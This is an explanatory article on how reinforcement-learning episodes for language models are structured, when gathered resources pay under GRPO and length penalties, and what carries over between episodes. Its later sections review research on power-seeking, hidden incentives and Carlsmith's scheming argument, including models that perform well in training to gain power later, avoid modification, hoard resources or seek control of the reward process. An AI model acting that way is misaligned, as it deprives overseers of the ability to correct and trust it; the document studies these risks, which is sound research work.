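# Episode structure of frontier reinforcement-learning environments and what carries over between episodes

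## What an episode is and when a gathered resource pays

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For some years they used it mostly to fit single replies to human preferences. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their start-up suppliers for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say a different wave of training began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories now also train models on code repositories, simulated websites and office software.

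The unit of this training is the episode, which is one attempt at one task, from a fresh starting state to a grade. In a short mathematics episode, the model only writes some reasoning and an answer. In a software episode, it may spend a hundred turns reading files, running programs and editing code, where a turn is one message from the model and whatever comes back. It may also write a helper script, install a package or leave itself notes.

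People gather resources such as tools, access and money because they expect to need them again. Whether training gives a model any reason to do the same depends on how long the resource lasts and whether its later uses raise a score that the training algorithm credits to the gathering. The question interests AI safety researchers in particular because they have long worried that training will teach systems to accumulate such resources as a general habit, since they help with almost any goal.

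### Tasks, environments and verifiers

Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions the model can take and the context that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the task specifies a code repository at a particular commit with a failing test suite, the environment provides the operating system and the tools, and the grader runs the tests. They see no need for an environment for most mathematics problems, since the model uses no tools.

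The terms "environment" and "task" are used inconsistently, as they point out. In older reinforcement-learning usage, the environment includes the reward rule and the distribution of starting states, and a task is just one starting state. Some practitioners now use "environment" for a single container with one task in it, while others use it for a whole collection of tasks. Coding environments commonly hold one task each because preparing a repository takes little work, while a clone of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds.

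An environment can contain hundreds of tasks without any attempt inheriting another's files. NVIDIA's *Environments*, a documentation page for its NeMo Gym training toolkit, specifies that every attempt starts from a clean state, so that attempts stay statistically independent and a reward reflects only what the agent did on that task. If attempt five began with attempt four's files, its score would partly measure attempt four's work. Returning to the prepared starting state is called a reset. Resets are standard enough that OpenEnv, an open-source framework for packaging environments as isolated containers, makes `reset()` one of the three main calls in its interface, along with `step()` to act and `state()` to inspect.

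The verifier is the program that grades an episode. It may compare a final answer with a stored one or run a test suite, and it often returns only 1 or 0. A rollout is the record of everything the model wrote, did and saw during the episode.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes an episode of software-engineering training at Amazon. The agent receives an issue to resolve in a repository at a fixed commit. It works in a sandbox, an isolated container that the service creates from a prepared image, where files, environment variables and background processes persist between commands. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, the difference between the edited code and the original commit, and applies it in a second sandbox created from the same image. Tests run there and produce the reward, and the trainer then releases both sandboxes. The patch might include a helper script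 from the repository, but by default neither sandbox's copy is available to later episodes.

### From a group of grades to a weight update

A grade by itself does not tell the algorithm whether an attempt was good for that task, since a pass on an easy problem means little. The usual remedy in published work is to run several attempts at the same task and compare them. DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

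$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. The group mean does that job for GRPO at much lower cost.

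Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does with pass-or-fail grades. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and they prove that the update on that task equals this number multiplied by a direction pointing from the failed attempts towards the successful ones. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when one does. When all eight pass or all fail, it is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

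Environment builders take this into account when setting task difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

GRPO is still in use. DeepSeek used it to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Amazon uses it in its Sandman runs. The code-editor company Cursor describes a modified form in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), including one change that matters for helper scripts, discussed below. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about the update rules behind their current models, so the details below may not apply to them, although much the same reasoning applies to any method that scores whole episodes after a reset.

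GRPO with a single final grade gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a script from turn 3 gets as much credit as the last edit at turn 170, with no discount for the delay. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, writes the general objective for multi-step agents as a sum of rewards in which later ones can count for less. It contrasts this with preference training on single replies, where the horizon (the length of the episode, here in turns) is one, so there is no later turn to prepare for.

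Uniform credit is also crude. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes scoring individual turns, argues that a final grade can rank a successful attempt above a failed one but cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same attempt. A pointless script in a passing attempt therefore gets credit. *TRIAGE* (2026) adds the opposite case, in which a useful step is penalized because the attempt failed. These errors tend to average out over many groups, because a step that has no effect on the result appears in both passes and failures, while a step that raises the pass rate is reinforced on average. But in any one update, the signal about a particular script is noisy.

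### What can last: files, text and weights

The effects of an agent's earlier activity could in principle persist in three places. The first is the state of the environment, meaning files, installed packages, running processes, account balances and permissions. The second is the text the model reads, either in its current context or in a memory file that the surrounding software loads later. The third is the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts.

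*AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training agents on many tasks at once, formally separates environment state, context and weights. The state at each step is a pair, environment state and context, and the weights determine how likely each action is, given the text so far. NVIDIA's documentation makes a similar division. A language model performs stateless inference, which means it retains nothing from earlier calls, so a surrounding program, the agent harness, manages the context and passes it back to the model.

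The first two normally last within an episode. Context can run out, so some developers use compaction, in which the model replaces a long history with a summary so that the same episode can continue. Cursor trains on episodes that include compaction and applies the final reward to every token the model produced, including the summaries. Training can therefore reward the model for using a small number of tokens on a good summary that helps it later in the same episode.

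Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that little or no information typically passes from one episode to the next, and that the agent aims only at outcomes within the current episode. They saw this as a limitation and wanted agents to live in long streams of experience. Their description of what passes between episodes fits the environment state and text in the clean-start designs at NVIDIA and Amazon. It cannot be true of the weights, and Silver and Sutton don't claim that it is, since a footnote in their paper lists weight updates among the ways an agent adapts.

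Weight updates carry over to later episodes even when the sandbox is reset, so a model can get better at writing helper scripts even if resets delete the ones it wrote. Skill can also be transferred between models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation instead of a mixed reinforcement-learning stage. In on-policy distillation, one model learns from other models' assessments of its own outputs. Weights can also change during an episode. Cursor's system can load new weights partway through a rollout, so the end of an attempt may come from a slightly different model than the beginning.

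Persistence alone does not create a trained incentive to leave resources for later episodes. Suppose a reset misses a cache directory, and a later episode finds a useful script there. If the later attempt passes because of the script, GRPO will credit that attempt's tokens, including the ones that found and ran it. The tokens that wrote the script belong to an earlier episode with its own grade, so they receive no further credit. Similarly, an attempt that happens to teach the model something valuable through weight changes gets no extra reward when later attempts benefit.

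### The condition for an asset

Here, an asset is something that an agent spends time or other resources to acquire, and whose later use raises reward that training credits to the acquisition. The credited span is the stretch of activity over which training can assign that credit. For GRPO, this span is the episode. Joe Carlsmith's more general term, the "incentivized episode", refers to the span over which training actively pushes a model to optimize.

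Let $c$ be the cost of acquiring the thing, $b_j$ the benefit of its $j$-th use, and $p_j$ the probability that this use takes place before the credited span ends. Acquiring pays, on average, when

$$\sum_j p_j b_j > c.$$

Any use a resource would have had after a reset adds nothing to the sum, however valuable. Unspent money adds nothing if the reset deletes the account, and neither does a password to a server that no longer exists.

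Both sides of the inequality are measured in reward. A script saves turns, but saving turns matters in training only if a limit or a penalty makes it affect the reward. When the grade is only pass or fail, acquiring a resource is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing.

Suppose an agent fixes bugs, and each fix takes 20 turns. It can use 15 turns to write a helper script that cuts each fix to 16 turns. To pass, it must finish all the fixes within the turn limit.

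| Episode | Turn limit | Turns without script | Turns with script | Grade without | Grade with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fix | 60 | 20 | 31 | pass | pass |
| Ten fixes in one workspace | 180 | 200 | 175 | fail | pass |

Writing the script adds 11 turns to a single fix and leaves the grade unchanged. Over ten fixes in one episode, it saves 25 turns, which here is enough to finish within a limit the agent would otherwise exceed. If the same ten bugs are split into ten episodes with a reset after each, the script wastes turns again. An agent that writes it every time uses 310 turns in total, compared with 200 for one that never writes it.

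Whether the script improves the grade depends on the turn limit as much as on the number of fixes. The script begins to save turns overall at the fourth fix (79 turns against 80), but under a pass-or-fail grade the saving matters only if the limit is high enough for an attempt with the script to finish and too low for one without it. With ten fixes, that means a limit from 175 to 199 turns. Both attempts fail at a limit of 170, and both pass at 200. A long episode with a generous limit may therefore give no extra reward for investing in the script, even though any sensible engineer would do so.

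GRPO turns the outcomes in the table into updates by comparing attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts at the ten-fix task write the script, those two pass and the other six fail, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The attempts that write the script get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rest get about −0.58, which strongly reinforces writing scripts. All eight attempts at the one-fix task pass, so every advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages the script.

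Because of that zero, easy one-fix tasks won't remove the script habit from a model that picked it up on ten-fix tasks. The wasted turns don't make the model fail. If a few one-fix tasks run long, though, training pushes weakly against the habit, because it makes the model fail some of them. For example, a bug that takes 50 turns to fix without the script takes 61 with it, which is over the 60-turn limit.

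Training can reinforce script-writing only if the model writes a script in at least one attempt. If it does so 5% of the time, and only attempts with a script pass, a group of eight attempts has about a 66% chance of containing no pass, in which case the model learns nothing from the group. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, for which the chance is about 4%.

### What a length penalty changes

Many training set-ups subtract something for length, so an attempt with fewer turns scores higher even when the grade is the same. Suppose that a pass earns 1 and each turn subtracts 0.001. On the one-fix task, the plain attempt now scores 0.980 and the script attempt 0.969. On the ten-fix task, with a limit of, say, 250 turns so that both attempts pass, the script attempt scores 0.825 and the plain attempt 0.800. The break-even point at the fourth fix did not affect the grade alone, but with the penalty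 it is where the script attempt starts to score higher. It stays there under any penalty that rises with the number of turns.

The effect of this small difference on training depends heavily on the algorithm. In the eight one-fix attempts, two with the script and six without, the gap in reward is only 0.011. But GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the attempts with the script get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These advantages have the same magnitudes as in the ten-fix case, where the script determined whether an attempt passed. Cursor cites this problem as its reason for leaving out the division, which gives small differences in behaviour enormous weight when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Without the division, the advantage for attempts with the script is about −0.008 on the one-fix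 task, compared with +0.75 on the ten-fix task under its 180-turn limit and a purely pass-or-fail grade.

What the penalty counts matters too. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a paper on the choice of optimizer for training software agents, combines a pass-or-fail grade on the final patch with a length penalty on individual responses, which reaches its maximum for responses over 2,048 tokens. Fifteen short turns spent on a script could escape that penalty entirely. Cursor's version would catch them. Its input $x$ is a weighted mix of several kinds of tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and the penalty is

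$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

with $k$ and $q$ setting the curvature. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and more patience on hard ones. For investments this has a slightly perverse effect. If $x$ counts only turns, and $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$ (values picked for illustration), the 11 wasted turns on the one-fix task cost 5.9 units, while the 25 turns saved on the ten-fix task are worth 5.6. The penalty discourages a useless script on a short job a little more than it rewards a useful one on a long job. DeepSeek varied the price of length within a single model family, applying different length penalties and context windows when it trained each of DeepSeek-V4's reasoning modes, so the same script could be worth writing in one mode and a waste in another.

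## Early arguments about episode length and incentives, 2019–2023

Before developers trained language models on long software tasks, several researchers tried to work out when a learning system would gather resources and how far ahead training would push it to plan. They used proofs, toy environments and thought experiments, not measurements of laboratories' training runs. Their arguments therefore rest on assumptions about training that may hold at only some laboratories.

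### What the discount factor does to options

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that resources help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. The agent always sees which state it is in, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

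To measure how well placed an agent is before anyone has fixed its goal, they defined

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted total available from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average runs over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes credit for the state where the agent happens to start, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step scale. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

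Turner illustrates the role of $\gamma$ with a small game. The agent can take candy, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays forever in whichever of the three it picks. Each state, including the waiting state, gets a random reward between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so candy and waiting are equally likely to be the better choice. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, only the final state matters. Two of the three final states lie behind the waiting state, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. For values in between, the probability works out as

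$$P(\text{waiting is optimal}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{6}$$

because the waiting state is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two random rewards is worth 2/3 on average, and the chance that candy's reward falls below any given value equals that value. At $\gamma = 0$, being able to choose later is worth nothing.

The general proofs rest on a symmetry. Suppose that going right gives access to a copy of everything available on the left, plus something more. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that makes right better. Left therefore cannot be better for more than half of the ways to rearrange the rewards among states. Exact copies are rare in practice, but the requirement is looser at $\gamma = 1$, where only the long-run average reward matters. Going right then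 only needs to give access to more final states, regardless of the paths to them. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state while survival leaves thousands of possibilities, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that its designers can shut down.

Gaining POWER is not always optimal. In one of their counterexamples, with $\gamma$ approaching 1, the agent chooses between a state with POWER of 3/4 and another with 2/3. Going to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. In one of Turner's examples, with $\gamma = 0.12$ and high rewards more common than low ones, going straight to a dead end has about a 91% chance of being optimal.

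A training episode doesn't discount rewards this smoothly. GRPO with a single final grade applies no discount within the episode and counts no reward after it ends. The strongest theorems assume that the agent keeps collecting reward in its final state forever, but no such state exists once the sandbox is deleted.

The theorems are also results about most reward functions, while a software task has just one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the reward functions used in practice are not a random sample, because designers try to choose good ones. Training on thousands of different tasks comes closer to the theorems' average over reward functions, provided that the same kind of resource is available and useful in most of the tasks. Turner's follow-up post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the assumptions that remained after he had extended the proofs to random environments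 and to agents that discount the future. He still needed optimal behaviour and a finite environment that the agent can see in full, and neither condition holds for a language model debugging an unfamiliar repository.

### Longer horizons on a grid

Later experiments calculated POWER numerically on gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays put. The centre of an open three-by-three grid has more POWER than a corner because every cell is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

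In a maze, the positions with the most POWER depend on the agent's planning horizon. At $\gamma = 0.01$, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All the junctions score about the same, because the agent in effect considers only its next move. At $\gamma = 0.99$, POWER concentrates in a few cells near the middle of the maze. For example, two junctions have the same number of exits, but one is within 7 steps of every cell and the other is at least 10 steps from the far corner. Only a far-sighted agent has a reason to prefer one to the other. The same pattern appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells.

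POWER rises in every cell as the horizon lengthens, but fewer cells stand out from the rest. The experimenters took this as a hint that far-sighted agents with different goals might compete for the same few positions. These runs could not test that because they had only one agent on the map.

In a coding sandbox, a working build may be like the central cell in a gridworld, since it helps with most of the edits that might follow and matters more when many edits remain. The gridworld results make it plausible that longer episodes raise the value of a few such general-purpose resources. They provide no evidence about whether training would teach a model to look for these resources, because the optimal policies were calculated directly rather than learned from experience.

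### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A training process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which items earn reward, can change what the trained agent does. Suppose that every setting that leads to an outcome in a small set $A$ has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead to an outcome in a larger set $B$. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

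They worked through the consequences for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items across many rooms. In their version, the reward depends only on the items held at the end of the episode, so it resembles a graded coding task more closely than the never-ending environments of the earlier theorems do. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to the items. An algorithm that explores better can reach a sword three rooms away. If its training leaves it in the first room, where there is only a key, swapping the key's reward with the sword's will make it leave to get the sword.

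Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. In their example, though, the agent leaves the room only to raise its score in the current game, and the argument gives it no reason to stock up on keys for the next one.

Turner himself later criticised the original theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of them, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its treatment of the reward function as the agent's goal. He now argues that reward during training works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, strengthening whatever computation produced the behaviour without determining what, if anything, the agent wants. He thinks the 2022 paper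 is more likely to apply to realistic training. His objection doesn't affect the asset condition from the previous section, which concerns the behaviours that updates strengthen rather than what a model wants.

Thorstad (2026) raises a different problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Showing that something would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He cites the model in the 2019 paper as one that leaves this gap open. Training can close part of this gap for ordinary resources inside an episode, since an agent that scores higher whenever it builds a test script will learn to build test scripts. This does not show that an agent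 would disempower humanity, which is the conclusion Thorstad disputes.

### Can a short-sighted learner invest in the future?

A designer might hope to stop a learner from giving up reward now for more reward in later episodes by giving it no credit for later rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data or situations it will face later. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent.

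Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner, which counts only the current reward ($\gamma = 0$), should still learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues treat cooperation as failing the test, because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

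The learner had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. It was trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. On its own, this learner almost never ended up cooperating.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Performance here meant the reward on the last step before each comparison. With large populations and short comparison intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though the inner algorithm was still completely myopic.

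In the table, a learner that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 at the moment of comparison and one that has been defecting for a while scores −0.5, so the selection step copies the cooperator. A learner that has only just switched to defecting scores 0.5, which keeps defection from disappearing. The outer loop can select for behaviour that gives up reward now for more later, because it compares learners after the later reward has arrived.

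Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and ran a control experiment for each. To test whether optimizing over a longer period is enough to produce cooperation, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. They argued that this happens because an agent cooperating now was probably also cooperating a step ago, so cooperation is correlated with high current rewards even though it doesn't cause them.

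That correlation can mislead even a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with $\gamma = 0$. They started the agent in the favourable state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. Without those conditions it always learned to defect, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

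Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. This reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most settings, but cooperation still reached about 20% when ten learners were compared after every step.

The remedy failed in a second, less artificial experiment, which simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users came back. Adding population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests further, at least among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues had built the environment so that recommendations would change users, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased the change.

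For a similar effect to occur in language-model training, a model would have to encounter the results of its own earlier episodes, and some process would have to favour it for the later gains. A complete reset between episodes prevents the first. A cache that survives resets but serves every training run equally might not produce the effect either, because one run's investment would help its competitors just as much, as in context swapping. It is riskier to give each version of a model its own persistent workspace and keep whichever version scores best at the end.

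### The incentivized episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he called scheming. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, one that concerns what happens after the episode, so Carlsmith had to say where an episode ends.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that designers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode ends when later consequences can no longer affect the training updates. In one of his examples, training runs from 1 January to 1 July, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be far shorter.

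The two often coincide, especially when the environment resets, but Carlsmith warns against assuming that they do. As he understands the standard architecture, training a language model to predict the next token also rewards computation at one position that helps it predict later tokens, so it would be a mistake to treat each prediction as a separate episode.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent must choose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. As he understands it, simple policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE learn to take the point. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's choice is between 10 and 11 points, and otherwise it is between 0 and 1, so taking the point is better by 1 in either case. Generous agents live through better days, but the update doesn't credit the policy that brought those days about.

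He is not entirely sure of this. If the agent can't tell which kind of day it is in, and updates are larger the more the reward exceeds expectations, a good day might at first strengthen whatever the agent happened to do. GRPO largely avoids this problem when all the attempts in a group start from the same state, because any inherited advantage raises the group's mean reward along with each attempt's reward.

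Outer loops that select among agents or training methods can lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines designers who have 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to win the last one would have an advantage. Researchers create a similar pressure when they try several training methods and keep the most successful. Carlsmith expects such pressures to be much weaker than those from direct updates, because researchers make one choice among runs while training involves a very large number of gradient steps.

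A reader of Carlsmith's online version suggested defining an episode as everything on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward. This definition fits sandboxed training well because it takes into account where the actions have effects as well as when. It would include a shared package cache if the cache's contents could affect the grade, but exclude a file that no later step reads.

### Gold coins and goals without an end date

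Training that never rewards anything beyond the episode may still produce a model that cares about what comes after. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get gold coins over all time". As long as it is unaware of other episodes and has few chances to trade coins now for coins later, this goal produces the same behaviour and reward as the intended one. If the model later understands its situation, it might conclude that it can get more coins in the long run by performing well, avoiding modification and waiting for a chance to act more freely.

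Carlsmith's basic reason why a model might learn the unlimited goal is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of solving it, and that goal need not expire after five minutes. The model may also learn a limit that isn't in calendar time, such as 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, and it is unclear how that limit would carry over to real-world work that lasts for days.

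The main argument against models developing longer-term goals is that training penalizes such goals whenever pursuing them costs reward. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem will get a bad grade if it spends them writing an appeal for mathematicians to solve it sometime in the next century. Designers can also create such situations deliberately. For example, they can offer a model that wants gold coins a chance to give up coins now for coins later, and penalize it if it accepts. Carlsmith considers this promising as long as the model doesn't understand that it is in training, because otherwise it might turn down the offer for strategic reasons and keep its goal.

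Resetting the sandbox between episodes weakens both this correction and the incentive to invest. If nothing can carry over, a model rarely has to choose between its grade and a later benefit, so training has few chances to penalize it for choosing the later benefit.

A small-scale experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, offers a precedent for a resource becoming a goal in its own right. An agent learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that the range of likely errors narrows as models learn from broader data. He asked GPT-4o about the strategy, and it responded that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive. But a model can give that answer and still have learned to hoard, so the response is weak evidence of how it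 would behave.

### Would longer episodes make this more likely?

Carlsmith considers episodes that last a month. A model that only wants reward within the episode would have a reason to support efforts to seize control of the reward process if those efforts brought it reward within the month. It would look more like a schemer even though it had no goal beyond the episode.

The basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies to month-long episodes as well as five-minute ones, because no update can depend on what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would get more practice at predicting distant consequences and be more in the habit of planning for them, both of which could help it pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a whole month is more likely to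 end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits that he doesn't know how to justify this. Appealing to simplicity wouldn't help, because "five minutes" is hardly a simpler idea than "a month".

This part of his argument depends on how models generalize, which episode length alone does not determine. Two laboratories could both use eight-hour episodes and get different results if only one included tasks where planning past the deadline reduced reward.

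Short episodes can also teach long-term goals if the grader considers later effects. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants an AI to maximize profit over the next year. Waiting a year for each grade would be impractical, so a supervisor scores short pieces of work by how much they seem likely to contribute. The model might learn to please the supervisor, but if the supervisor's judgement is good enough, the best strategy may be to care about the year's profit, even though it comes too late to affect the training updates. Carlsmith adds that such judgements are noisier than real outcomes, which gives the model more opportunity to learn an unintended long-term goal.

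A grader that gives points for maintainable code does something similar on a smaller scale. It rewards work, such as clear documentation or a reusable tool, whose benefits would mostly come after the sandbox is gone. The reset doesn't remove the incentive to do this work, because the grade already includes credit for the expected later use. A test suite that checks only the current patch gives no such credit.

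## Mathematics and contest programming with a single graded answer, 2024–2026

The simplest episodes for training reasoning models consist of one problem, one stretch of reasoning and one graded answer. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of training prominent in 2024, but OpenAI published little about how it worked. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University who released their own training system openly, criticized the reports on both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 for leaving out key details. DeepSeek's paper on R1 now gives the main settings, so R1 is easier to examine than o1.

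### One episode of DeepSeek-R1's training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which had extra training stages to make its writing more readable and its answers more helpful. The training data included 26,000 mathematics problems, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. The prompts for these problems averaged 122 tokens (words or parts of words).

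The model reads a problem in a template that asks for reasoning and then an answer. It writes until it finishes or hits a token limit, with no tools or feedback. A program finds the final answer, which must be in a set format such as a box, and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for following the format. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

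Contest programming works in much the same way, except that the model submits a complete program, which must pass hidden tests of correctness and speed when the verifier runs it. Contest websites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and from the rest selected tests that incorrect submissions failed.

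DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes. The sampling temperature was 1, so each token was drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. An attempt could use up to 32,768 tokens before step 8,200 and up to 65,536 afterwards. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

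Mathematics may now take up a smaller share of training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought it "might be shrinking", and another said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

### Running out of tokens

Some attempts reach the length limit before giving an answer. Under R1's matching rule, such an attempt would score 0, like a wrong answer, because it has no answer to match. By default, *DAPO* also penalized any response that hit the limit. Its developers thought this added noise, since it could penalize sound reasoning just for being long. They first tried masking these attempts, which removed their effect on the update. In a series of runs that added one technique at a time, masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 30 to 36.

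Masking gives a model no reason to finish in time, however. The developers therefore also introduced a penalty that grows over the last stretch before the limit. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

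where $L_{\max}$ is the limit, 20,480 tokens in their runs, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. They add this to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one:

| Response length in tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

The first 16,384 tokens carry no length penalty, so extra thinking within that limit is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a correct answer at all. After that, every 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so each additional 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points to offset the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41.

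The system also discards groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect, which avoids the inflated advantages that led Cursor to change GRPO.

Researchers were still using the length penalty in 2026, with various settings. In *ReSPO* (2026) it starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the response limit. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) combines it with a reward of −2 for no boxed answer and −1 for a wrong one. An attempt that runs out of tokens before answering therefore scores −3, two points less than a wrong answer given before the penalty starts. This scoring favors stopping to guess when few tokens remain. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the formula to costs other than tokens.

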